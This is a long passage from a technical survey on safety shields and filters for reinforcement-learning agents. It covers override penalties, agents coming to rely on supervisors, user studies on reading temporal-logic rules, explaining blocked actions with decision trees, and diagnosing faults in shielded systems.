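Suppose a task has 20 states, each with one best safe action and one unsafe action, and the supervisor always replaces the unsafe action with the best safe one. A policy can propose either action in each state and still be optimal, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, optimal policies. Only one of them never triggers an override. They all earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on things like the policy's starting values and the random seed.

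An agent that learns only from executed actions can still come to rely on its supervisor. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers with two algorithms, for a million steps each. In one version, they recorded the backup's action in the training data in place of every unrecoverable proposal. The final policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. In the other version, they recorded the unrecoverable proposal with a penalty and ended the episode there. Those policies made no unrecoverable proposals in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

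### What an override penalty can do

With a perfect filter, an override penalty gives the agent an incentive to propose safe actions without lowering the best possible return. This follows from the definition of a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem.

Let J(π) be the return of policy π when it runs through the filter, and J* the highest such return. Let N(π) be the expected number of overrides, with an override at step t counting as γᵗ. If each override costs λ, which is greater than zero, the agent's return becomes

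J_λ(π) = J(π) − λN(π).

The argument has three steps:

1. A penalty can't raise any policy's return, so no policy can earn more than J*.
2. Take a policy that earns J* without the penalty, and build a second policy that directly proposes whatever the filter executed for the first. Those actions are safe, so the filter leaves them unchanged. The second policy therefore behaves identically, triggers no overrides and still earns J*.
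3. If a policy has any chance of triggering an override, N(π) is above zero. The policy then earns less than J* and is not optimal.

This holds for any positive penalty. In the 20-state example, if the agent visits every state, only one of the million policies remains optimal. Switching the filter off would not change that policy's behaviour in the same environment, because the filter never altered its actions.

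Learning algorithms usually find only near-optimal policies, so the size of the penalty matters. If a policy's penalised return is within ε of J*, the equation implies that N(π) is at most ε/λ. In the docking task, λ was 0.001 and γ about 0.989, so a policy that triggered an override at every step of an endless run would lose only about 0.09 in return, while a successful docking earned 1. This may be why PPO agents trained with barrier filters and this penalty still triggered about 200 overrides per attempt in two dimensions. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

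A larger penalty can make the agent too cautious. Many algorithms for continuous actions add random variation to each proposal so that the agent explores. Suppose the best speed is the limit of 5 metres per second, and the proposals vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the proposals exceed the limit if they average 5, but only about 2% do if they average 4. A large penalty therefore teaches the agent to drive more slowly than it needs to. The second step of the argument fails here because a policy with this much variation can't propose exactly 5 every time.

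The second step can also fail when the filter is imperfect. For example, the filter might override an action that it would have used as a replacement, or the backup might have a manoeuvre that the policy lacks.

The supervisor also limits exploration by keeping the agent inside the safe set, and the agent learns about penalties only in the states it visits. Without the supervisor, one unsafe proposal can take the agent into states it has never experienced. While the supervisor is on, a policy that makes an unsafe proposal on 0.1% of steps looks almost independent of it, but over 1,000 steps that policy has a 63% chance of making at least one unsafe proposal.

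Retraining during operation can help. Phan and colleagues retrained their rover's policy in shadow mode, while the backup controlled the rover. Before retraining, the policy proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Extending the original training by three million samples helped less.

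### Does reliance matter if the supervisor stays on?

If the supervisor is always on, a policy that needs it may be good enough. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that trains the policy through a learned filter, puts no safety term in the task reward, and deploys the policy and filter together. Oh et al. and Wu et al. also recommend using the same filter in training and in operation.

An agent that has not come to rely on its supervisor may still need it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter's guarantee covers the corrected action, but not the policy without the filter. Even the *Snake* agent trained without a shield won 43 more of 1,000 games when it played with one.

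Reliance becomes dangerous when the supervisor fails. With the simulated-backup Simplex supervisor in two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained without a penalty needed an override on 28% of steps. Agents trained with penalties and no supervisor needed one on fewer than 0.1%. If a sensor fault made the supervisor miss one in every 1,000 unsafe proposals, the first group would carry out about 280 unsafe actions over a million steps, and the second group at most about one. The second group's advantage could be smaller if its policies used the same faulty sensor, because they might then propose more unsafe actions.

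**Model error** can make a policy depend more on its supervisor. Haroon and colleagues tested their cart policy on a system 30% lighter than the one it had trained on, and overrides rose from almost none to 13.9% of steps. Every episode still ended safely, which supports leaving the supervisor on. But the supervisor had not been adjusted and predicted danger with the same outdated model, so a larger error could have made both fail. Varying the mass by up to 40% during training removed the policy's sensitivity to the change. A low override rate therefore shows only that a policy can manage without its supervisor under the conditions tested.

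An agent can also perform worse when it is moved to a new machine or paired with a supervisor it did not train with. In three-dimensional docking, one of Hamilton and colleagues' barrier filters intervened at every step. PPO agents trained with penalties and no supervisor docked in 80% of tests on their own, but in only 3% with this filter on.

If a policy relies on its supervisor, adjusting the supervisor can change how the agent behaves. Suppose a vehicle's policy always commands 8 metres per second and the filter limits the speed to 5. If engineers raise the limit to 7 for a wider road, the vehicle will drive at 7, although nobody has retrained the policy or tested it at that speed. A policy that had learned to command 5 would continue at 5. Engineers can check for this reliance by running the on–off test in a simulator before they change the limit.

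## Does a supervisor make the system easier to understand?

Suppose the hot-water tank holds 94 litres, the agent tries to open the inlet valve, and the shield blocks it. An engineer might ask what rule the shield enforces, why opening the valve at 94 litres would break it, and why the agent tried to open the valve. The shield helps with the first question, because someone had to write the rule down. It may help with the second if engineers add a way to explain its decisions. It doesn't help with the third, because the agent's policy is usually still a neural network.

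### Can people read the safety rule?

Researchers who work with temporal logic often describe its formulas as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a rule written in signal temporal logic, which can refer to numbers and time intervals. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. On average they were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

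Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones a safety check is meant to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

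*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with 55 people, tested whether working through examples would correct this. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before approving it, or a losing route that obeyed it before rejecting it. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 62% without drawing routes, 66% with drawing, and 67% when software also checked that their routes obeyed the rule. The differences were not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. When a rule was flawed, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rejected it. They could follow the rule, but their winning examples did not show them how it could fail. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for losing routes that obey the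 rule and show them to the person checking.

Both tasks were harder than reading many safety rules, because people had to check that the agent would reach its goal as well as stay safe, and most were new to the notation. A rule that keeps the water level between 0 and 100 litres is much easier to read. Experience does not remove the problem, though. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of students learning temporal logic.

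### Why a shield can be hard to read

Someone who fully understands the rule may still not know which actions the shield will block. The tank's rule refers only to 0 and 100 litres, but its shield restricts the valve at 4 and 93 litres. A shield often stores these restrictions as a table of the actions allowed in each state, without the reasons for them. Because the method of Alshiekh and colleagues combines the rule with the abstraction, more detail in either makes the table longer. Some tables have hundreds of thousands of entries.

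Engineers often shorten such a table by turning it into a decision tree. The reader starts at the top, answers yes-or-no questions such as "is the distance below 5 metres?", and ends at a leaf that gives the result. For a policy that always picks one of five actions, there are only five possible results. A shield may allow any combination of the five, so there are 32, including the one that allows nothing. The tree must separate any two states whose allowed actions differ. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) say in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such trees often become too large to explain the shield in practice.

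Other supervisors can be much easier to read than the policy, or just as hard. The formula for the car's spare distance, h = d − v²/10, is short enough to check by hand. A learned safety critic gives a risk estimate, but the network that produces it is as opaque as the policy.

### Explaining one blocked action

Rieder and colleagues divide the explanation into smaller trees. They compare the risk of each action with the shield's threshold, which puts every state into one of four categories:

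- **Safe:** every action is within the threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the threshold, but no violation has happened yet. The shield allows only the least risky action.
- **Unsafe:** the violation has already happened.

In their example, an operator asks why the shield blocked a vehicle from keeping its current speed. The vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7.

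Before the vehicle starts, the software builds a decision tree that sorts all states into the four categories. The first answer comes from this tree. It classes distances from 3 to 10 metres as critical, and the obstacle is 4 metres away, so the operator learns that some actions are too risky here, but not which ones.

The software then builds a local tree that covers only the states in the same leaf as the current state. Here the shield allows only braking below 5 metres, and above that the vehicle may also keep its speed.

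If the operator still wants to know what would go wrong, the software builds an execution tree. The tree starts with the blocked action and assumes that the vehicle takes the safest action at every later step. Here the blocked action is keeping the current speed, which would bring the vehicle to position 5, two metres from the obstacle. Even if the vehicle then braked, it would collide within two steps.

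When outcomes depend on chance, the algorithm adds the most likely paths to a violation to the execution tree until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In one test, a robot had to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. On each move, it had a 5% chance of slipping in another direction, and the threshold was 7.5%. The tree for a blocked move north contained paths with a total probability of 8%. The true risk may be higher, because the algorithm stops adding paths once it has enough to justify the block.

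An engineer can dispute specific steps in an execution tree. For example, if the real vehicle can brake harder than the tree assumes, the engineer can see at which step the prediction goes wrong.

The table gives the sizes for simulated highway driving, where the shield keeps cars 20 metres apart, and for an aircraft that must stay near the centreline of a taxiway. The sizes for local trees are averages.

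| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the state tree | Nodes in a local action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
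| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. In the largest task, splitting the tree means the reader needs two trees of about 50 nodes each instead of one with 555. With three lanes and a fixed speed, splitting saves almost nothing. Some local trees are also much larger than average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one had 81 nodes while the others stayed small, so an operator who asked about a state covered by that tree would get a much longer explanation.

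The trees stay small partly because engineers supplied useful quantities for the questions, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues report that another such quantity would shrink the largest state tree drastically, but choosing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. Each local tree in that task also took a few seconds to compute on a laptop, which is fast enough for an engineer reviewing a drive but too slow for someone who has to react on a motorway.

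Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in each tree. They did not test whether people understood the trees, but they mention a user study as possible future work.

### Smaller shields and shorter programs

Other researchers have made the whole shield smaller, often so that it fits in the memory of a small onboard computer. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides continuous quantities into cells and then merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangles. The merged shield allows the same actions as the original in every state.

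One example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing by hitting it when it is at least 4 metres up. Merging reduced that shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 rectangles. Half of the original cells described a ball that had already stopped, so part of the reduction was easy. For a circuit that raises the voltage of a power supply, merging reduced 136,800 cells to 571 rectangles, and for a small water tank, it reduced 168 to 24.

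Exact merging also preserves any mistakes in the original shield. The tool approximates the shield by simulating from sample points in each cell, so it can miss rare outcomes, although none of the 10,000 test runs was unsafe. The list of 2,972 rectangles also doesn't include a reason for any of them. Brorholt and colleagues say that explaining why the shield marks a state as unsafe would help with debugging.

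A year earlier, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, made shields smaller by changing the quantities that describe the system. Instead of the ball's height and speed, they used its energy and speed. For a ball of 1 kilogram at height p and speed v, the energy is

E = 9.81p + v²/2.

A ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air, so a coarse grid works well. For example, a ball at rest 5 metres up has an energy of 49.05 joules, and it has the same energy after falling a metre. The number of cells fell from 520,000 to 650, and the matching decision tree shrank from 940 nodes to 49. The method computes a new shield, which may allow different actions from the old one in some states, but the proof of safety carries over to the original system.

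Someone who knows physics may find a rule about energy clearer than one about height and speed. The researchers' cart-and-pole example has no such natural quantity. There they fitted a curve to the boundary of a rough shield and described the pole by its angle θ and by

z = ω + 4.55θ + 141.7θ³,

where ω is how fast the angle changes. The decision tree shrank from 99 nodes to 32, but a reader now has to interpret questions about z, which has no everyday meaning. By node count the new tree is three times easier to understand, which seems doubtful.

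Shields can also take the form of short programs. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a tool called Aegis that produces them. For a quadcopter with tilt angle η and angular velocity ω, its shield first computes a reference command,

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

If the policy's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.31, so the shield lets a command of 0.2 through but replaces a command of 0.5 with κ.

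This calculation is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how the quadcopter would respond to a command of 0.5. The program measures only how far the command is from one that Shi and colleagues have verified as safe. An older method, VRL, predicts the next state and checks it with a 15-term polynomial. That program is much harder to read, but its test is closer to what an engineer wants to know, which is whether the next state is safe. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on safety, speed, memory use and unnecessary interventions. On average, the Aegis shields used less time and memory and intervened less often.

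### Has anyone tested whether people understand the supervisor?

The nearest user study, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), had 83 people drive in a racing simulator. One group had a filter that made small, smooth corrections, another had a filter that took over at the last moment, and a third had no filter. After the assisted session, drivers rated several statements, including one that the assistant's actions "made sense to me". Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter, even though the smooth filter intervened for more of the session (30.3% compared with 19.7%).

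These ratings record how well people think they understand a filter, which can differ from how well they actually understand it. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred English to formulas but were no more accurate with it. Hurley and colleagues cite a review of explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when their reported understanding and trust rose. The drivers had another advantage over an engineer watching a learned policy, because they knew what they were trying to do when the filter intervened.

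None of these studies measures whether people understand a learning agent that has a supervisor. In a direct test, researchers would show people new situations and ask which actions the shield will block and why. They would then compare the answers of people who had seen the explanations with the answers of people who had not.

### What the supervisor leaves unexplained

Even a perfect explanation of the shield covers only part of the agent's behaviour. In the obstacle example, the trees explain why the shield stopped the vehicle from keeping its speed, but not why the policy selected that action. In a safe state, where the shield allows every action, the trees don't show what the vehicle will do next. The abstraction limits the explanation further, as with the delivery drone, whose shield ignores its destination and so can't include the most likely reason for a turn in its explanations.

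A policy may have a low override rate without having learned the safety rule. Wu and colleagues describe how their robots learned to cooperate with the filter and avoid unnecessary overrides. A robot might do this because it has learned what makes it fall, or only because it has learned which actions the filter interrupts. Either would reduce the number of overrides, so we can't tell from that number which one the robot has learned.

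A shield can also make a policy look more careful than it is. Someone who read the shield's rule and watched the *Snake* agents of Könighofer and colleagues play with the shield on could easily conclude that the policies had learned to avoid collisions, when the shield was preventing many of the collisions.

Engineers therefore need separate methods to explain the policy. Rieder and colleagues mention decision trees that imitate a trained policy, but a tree's explanation is wrong wherever the tree disagrees with the network.

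### Does a separate supervisor make auditing easier?

The case that a separate supervisor makes auditing easier is strongest when software can check the supervisor. Software can verify a shield against its rule and model once, whereas an auditor has to test or verify an entire end-to-end policy again after each change.

Hurley and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification from validation, which means checking whether the rule captures what people want. A proof can't establish this, so validation depends on human judgement, which was unreliable in both experiments on temporal logic. They also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. A supervisor makes the requirement explicit, which gives an auditor a chance to find mistakes in it.

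A readable model of the environment helps an audit only if someone reads it, and automation can make that less likely. The package in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates such a model with a single command. This saves a great deal of work because the user doesn't have to write the model, but they don't have to inspect it either.

Some learned monitors generate their own audit records. *StepSafe* (2026) describes one that can let an agent continue, stop it or ask for clarification. With each decision, the monitor identifies the violated constraint and the likely harm, and cites the earliest record that supports the decision. An auditor can look up that record and judge whether it justifies the intervention. However, the same trained model generates both the decision and the reasons, and it learned to produce the reasons from annotated examples. A plausible reason therefore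 does not prove what led the monitor to stop the agent.

Rieder and colleagues' execution trees are more trustworthy in this respect because they use the same risk calculation that blocked the action, but their risk estimates can still be wrong. In the three-lane highway task with variable speed, a few shielded cars crashed during training because the traffic model was not fully accurate. An auditor checking the decision trees for those moments would have found the cars' actions listed as allowed.

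## How does a supervisor change the search for faults?

In the three-lane highway task, some cars crashed even though the shield had allowed every action they took. An engineer investigating such a crash can leave the policy until last. The guarantee of a sound shield holds whatever the policy proposes, so a violation means that one of the guarantee's conditions failed:

- The specification omits the danger or describes it wrongly.
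- The abstraction excludes something the real system can do.
- The state translation, which turns measurements into states of the abstraction, produced the wrong state.
- A sensor gave a wrong or outdated reading.
- The shield's code contains an error, or the machine didn't carry out the action the shield chose.

A proof can make this list very specific. The simplest version of Feng and colleagues' train model assumes that the train accelerates at a rate A, brakes at a rate B and receives a new command at least every T seconds. At speed v, the shield lets the train accelerate only if the remaining track is at least

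vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, this comes to 230.4 metres. Suppose the train accelerates with exactly that much track left and overruns by about 15 metres. Either brakes that achieve only 0.93 m/s² or a brake command that arrived after 1.5 seconds would explain the overrun. Engineers can tell which it was from the logged speeds and command times.

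This reasoning is weaker for a shield that permits some risk. If the shield limits the risk of each run to 1%, 100 runs have up to an 8% chance of three or more violations by bad luck. The chance of five or more is about 0.3%, so the engineer should suspect the model.

### Catching a wrong model before an accident

An engineer can discover that the abstraction is wrong before a violation occurs. If the hot-water tank's level rises by 2.5 litres in a second and the abstraction allows at most 2, something is wrong even if the tank is half empty. Software can compare every step with the abstraction's predictions and raise an alarm when they don't match.

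*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* tests such a monitor in a simulated mine. A pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, when pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no pump setting obeys both rules. The monitor reports the broken assumption at that step, so the engineer knows which line of the specification to examine.

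A DQN agent with a fixed shield for both rules succeeded throughout training but failed completely when high water and methane occurred together. The success rate of two end-to-end methods with cost limits fell from 100% to 1%. Tests under training conditions would not have revealed any of these faults.

A monitor checks only the assumptions that someone wrote down, and it depends on the same measurements as the shield. A methane sensor stuck at zero would never trigger the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the fault may be in the sensor rather than the model, and the engineer needs a second measurement to find out which. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene. Later reasoning that is correct for that description can still be wrong about the street. To find this fault, an engineer can compare the descriptions with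 recordings that people have labelled independently.

### What the supervisor hides

A supervisor also removes the clearest sign of a bad policy, which is its safety violations. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to reach targets without a map. Without a shield, it succeeded in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. If a shield prevented every collision, an engineer who counted only collisions could not distinguish this policy from one that drives at every wall. The return may not reveal the difference either, since the agent that kept slipping into lava in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also earned a reasonable return.

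A supervisor makes poor task performance harder to trace, because the cause may be the policy, an over-strict supervisor or the way the two interact. An engineer can look for another controller, such as a planner or a hand-written program, that does the task well under the same supervisor. If one exists, the supervisor permits good performance, and the engineer should examine the policy and its training. If none exists, but a controller can do the task well without the supervisor while still obeying the written rule, the supervisor is too strict. If no controller can do the task well while obeying the rule, someone has to reconsider the rule or the task.

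A poor backup can also make a supervisor too strict, as with the drone under the bridge. One of the filters compared in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reduces this problem by varying when the backup would take over, which lets the policy run longer. If overrides disappear when the engineer changes the backup or its starting time, the policy's actions were probably not the problem.

### Rules that no controller can obey

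*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) observes that generating a controller automatically replaces the problem of designing the right system with the problem of designing the right specification. A specification is unrealisable if the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. In that case the algorithm can't produce a shield, so the fault is detected before the agent takes a step, though the failure alone doesn't show where the mistake is.

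*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of requirements that no controller can always meet. At each step, the environment picks a whole number x and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The environment can force a violation by picking 1 and then 2, because no whole number is both above 1 and below 2.

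Their method searches for the shortest list of environment moves that defeats every possible response, trying one move, then two, and so on. It can also search for strategies that react to the controller, but this takes much longer. On industrial benchmarks, one version searched for fixed lists of up to 100 moves in 8 to 14 seconds, after 3 to 7 seconds of preparation. The same version took 6 to 90 minutes to search for reactive strategies of up to 10 moves.

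In their drone example, a fixed list of gusts showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any response to counter. A reactive strategy showed that it also allowed the wind to reverse from one step to the next, which they consider unrealistic. An engineer could correct both assumptions about the wind.

Other tools find a set of conflicting requirements, called an unrealisable core. No controller can meet every requirement in the core, but a controller could meet the rest if the engineer dropped any one. The tools described in *Spectra* (2019) highlight the core in the specification's text and let the engineer play against the environment's winning strategy. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) found that most of the specifications it examined had more than one core, so fixing one conflict often leaves another.

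Sometimes the specification lacks an assumption about the environment. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes an algorithm that derives candidate assumptions from the environment's winning strategy. An engineer should review such assumptions, as the mine example shows. The requirement that the pump must eventually clear high water was unrealisable, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. The researchers added the assumption that methane will always eventually be absent for two steps in a row. Like "the drone eventually arrives", this assumption has no deadline, so no monitor can detect a violation unless the engineer adds a time limit, such as an hour.

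A realisable rule can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues introduce their method with a simplified agent that moves along a line and must not go below position 0. Their formula forbids steps below −1 whenever the position is below 1. A controller can always obey this by standing still, so the formula passes the realisability check. But from position 0.5 the formula allows a step of −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. An engineer could find this mistake by sampling positions and steps and checking whether the formula and the original requirement allow the same ones.

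### States with no allowed action

A shield may work for hours and then reach a state in which it allows no action. In a filter, the same fault appears as an optimisation problem with no solution. Kim and colleagues test shields for this fault before deployment by checking that a safe action exists for every possible observation and every internal state of the shield.

If the shield runs out of allowed actions anyway, the engineer should check whether the abstraction predicted the last transition. A correctly computed shield runs out of actions only if the system departs from the abstraction. So if the abstraction did predict the transition, the error is in the shield's computation or code. Otherwise, the engineer should check the abstraction, the state translation and the sensors.

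Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, tested a shield in a driving simulator. Their model divided the car's distance into 2-metre steps and its speed into steps of 1 metre per second. In the pedestrian tests, the shield occasionally had no action to allow, which they attribute to this rounding. The car still never violated its specification in those tests.

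### Chattering and delay

Overrides that switch on and off rapidly can come from chattering or from delay. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace chattering to filters that minimise only the next correction. Such a filter lets a drone fly very close to the limit and then has to correct it sharply. Their filter simulates the policy's next M proposals and minimises a weighted sum of all the corrections:

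w₀‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖².

On a real drone, looking ten steps ahead reduced the average swing near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Chattering can also cause what looks like a separate modelling fault. Engineers may have fitted the drone's model to slower commands, so its predictions can fail when commands change rapidly.

Delay produces a similar pattern. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step. If the readings are two steps old, a pedestrian who appears 7 metres away may be only 5 away. A shield that ignores the delay may brake too late, while one that allows for it brakes earlier and may switch on and off several times because the worst case often doesn't happen.

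The engineer can distinguish the two causes by replaying the run in a simulator and changing one thing at a time. If the switching stops when the delay is set to zero, delay was the cause. If it stops when the filter looks further ahead, or when a steady command replaces the policy, the cause was chattering. Timestamps on readings and commands show the real delay.

### Grids that do not fit the system

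A grid can make a shield too strict. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues describe a system whose paths circle a fixed point and never enter an obstacle unless they start inside it. On a coarse rectangular grid, their algorithm finds no safe strategy, because cells on a safe path also contain points that lead into unsafe cells. An engineer with this problem would see a large blocked area or get no shield at all. If recomputing the shield with smaller cells enlarges the allowed area, the grid was at least part of the problem.

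A grid can also make a shield too permissive. Brorholt and colleagues' 2025 tool can miss dangerous points between its samples. It also lets users save computation by leaving variables out of the grid, and it fixes each omitted variable at its starting value. If such a variable affects safety, the shield may allow unsafe actions. To test for these faults, engineers can run many shielded simulations with the full model, varying the omitted variables as well.

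Engineers also need to check the limits of the grid. By default, the tool reports an error when a simulation goes beyond them, but users can choose to treat everything outside as safe or as unsafe. In the bouncing-ball example, treating it as unsafe produces a shield that forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. The specification requires only that the ball not stop, so an engineer would not find the reason for this restriction there.

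### Overrides credited to the wrong action

When the learner records the wrong action or reward after an override, the robot can behave well while its policy stays bad. This fault shows up as an override rate that stops falling or corrections that keep getting larger. Markgraf and colleagues describe action aliasing, which has the same symptoms.

The engineer can take one override from the training data and compare the proposed action, the executed action and the action stored with the reward. The engineer can also train two copies of the policy from the same point, one with an override penalty and one without. If overrides fall only in the copy with the penalty, the learning signal was the problem.

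### A worked diagnosis

These tests depend on good records. For each override, the supervisor should log the time and place, the raw measurements, the state it derived from them, the proposed and executed actions, the rule involved and the next state. Zheng and colleagues add that operators need to know which assumption failed and whether a backup took control.

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 30 centimetres from shelves and people. A near-violation is a step with less than 35 centimetres of clearance. The engineer tests the trained policy in a detailed simulator with the supervisor on and off. All the numbers are invented.

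| Place | Overrides, early training | Overrides, late training | Near-violations, on | Return, on | Return, off | Trips with a violation, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Aisle entrance | 35% | 34% | 0.1% | 12 | 28 | 0% |
| Doorway | 30% | 29% | 0.2% | 25 | 14 | 40% |
| Ramp | 15% | 2% | 6% | 27 | 27 | 3% |

The separate rows show three different faults, but the overall override rate suggests steady progress. It falls from 25% to about 17% if the robot spends equal time in each place.

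At the aisle entrance, the robot obeys the rule without the shield and earns more than twice as much reward, so the shield is probably blocking behaviour that the rule permits. The aisle is 1.5 metres wide and the robot 0.6, which leaves 45 centimetres on each side when the robot is centred. But the grid's cells are 40 centimetres wide, so the shield must allow for the robot being 20 centimetres off centre, with only 25 centimetres of clearance. With 20-centimetre cells centred on the aisle, the worst-case clearance would be 35 centimetres and the shield could let the robot through.

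Without the supervisor, the policy breaks the rule in the doorway on 40% of trips, so it relies on the supervisor there. The learner stored each unsafe proposal in the training data with the full reward and no penalty. The engineer trains two copies, as described above. If the penalty doesn't help, the engineer next checks whether the policy's observations include the position of the door.

The ramp has few overrides but by far the most near-violations. A permissive shield may let a robot drive close to the limit, so the near-violations don't prove there is a fault. The engineer compares the recorded stops with the abstraction's predictions. From 2 metres per second, the abstraction predicts a stop within 1 metre, but the robot needs 1.4 metres because the ramp is wet. Once the engineer corrects the abstraction, overrides on the ramp will probably rise, and an engineer who looked only at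 the override rate would mistake this improvement for a setback.

### Finding the same fault in an end-to-end policy

Suppose an end-to-end policy hits shelves on the ramp. The penalty may be too small, the training data may contain too few wet floors, or the training run may have gone badly. No part of the network has a safety guarantee of its own, so the collision doesn't rule out any of these causes.

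Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a way to repair such a policy. A search program looks for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm adjusts a safety critic until it rates the known counterexamples unsafe, then adjusts the policy until the critic rates it safe from those states. It repeats both steps until the policy no longer reaches an unsafe state from any known counterexample, and then searches for new ones. If the search program always finds a counterexample when one exists, and the process ends, the final policy is safe. But the process may never end, and Boetius and Leue report no experiments.

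In the mine study, a program used counterexamples to repair the specification instead. It starts from the recorded steps that broke an assumption and weakens the assumptions until they fit the record. If no controller can then meet the requirements, it weakens those too. The repaired rules require the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. The agent with this adaptive shield succeeded in every deployment test, where success meant obeying the repaired rules.

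An engineer can read that change and object that it accepts a risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. A repair to a neural network changes many weights at once, and their values don't show which behaviour has changed. However, an end-to-end system has no abstraction, grid or override record that could be wrong, and no supervisor hides its mistakes during testing.

Nobody appears to have timed engineers looking for the same fault with and without a supervisor, so the benefit for debugging has not been measured. Zheng and colleagues argue that explicit descriptions of objects and their relations make faults easier to locate, but their paper is a research agenda and contains no such experiment. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016) describes software that generates controllers from specifications, and reports that counterexamples greatly simplified debugging. But users still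 had to write parts of the controller by hand to trace a failure, which required much the same knowledge as writing the whole controller.

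## What does a supervisor cost compared with end-to-end learning?

Most of the work on a supervisor comes before the agent takes its first step. End-to-end learning costs less at the start but more in training and testing, and much of that cost returns with every new task. The work on a supervisor has these parts:

| Part | What someone has to do | When the work returns |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | State what must never happen | When the rule changes |
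| Abstraction | Model what actions can lead to, and check the model against the real system | When the machine or its surroundings change |
| Synthesis | Run the algorithm that computes the shield or safe set | After a change to the rule or the abstraction |
| Translation | Write code that turns measurements into states of the abstraction | When the sensors or the abstraction change |
| Integration | Connect the supervisor to the learning program | When the learning software changes |
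| Computation | Provide a computer that can check each action in time | At every step |
| Testing | Test the supervisor alone and together with the policy | After any change |
| Upkeep | Notice when the rule, model or code is out of date | For as long as the system runs |

End-to-end learning avoids most of this work, though engineers still have to define a violation well enough for software to detect it.

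### Why few researchers use shields

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* names two barriers that have kept shields out of most reinforcement learning research. The first is that the software was hard to use. Tempest, an earlier program by the same team, was the only tool they knew of that computes shields for probabilistic environments. It ran mainly from the command line, while most researchers train agents in Python. Users had to manage its C++ components, read its output table into their own program, and write code to connect it to each learning framework.

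The second barrier is building a model of the environment. Someone has to write it in a language such as PRISM, which is made for probabilistic models and which many reinforcement learning researchers don't know, and decide which details to leave out without losing the safety guarantee.

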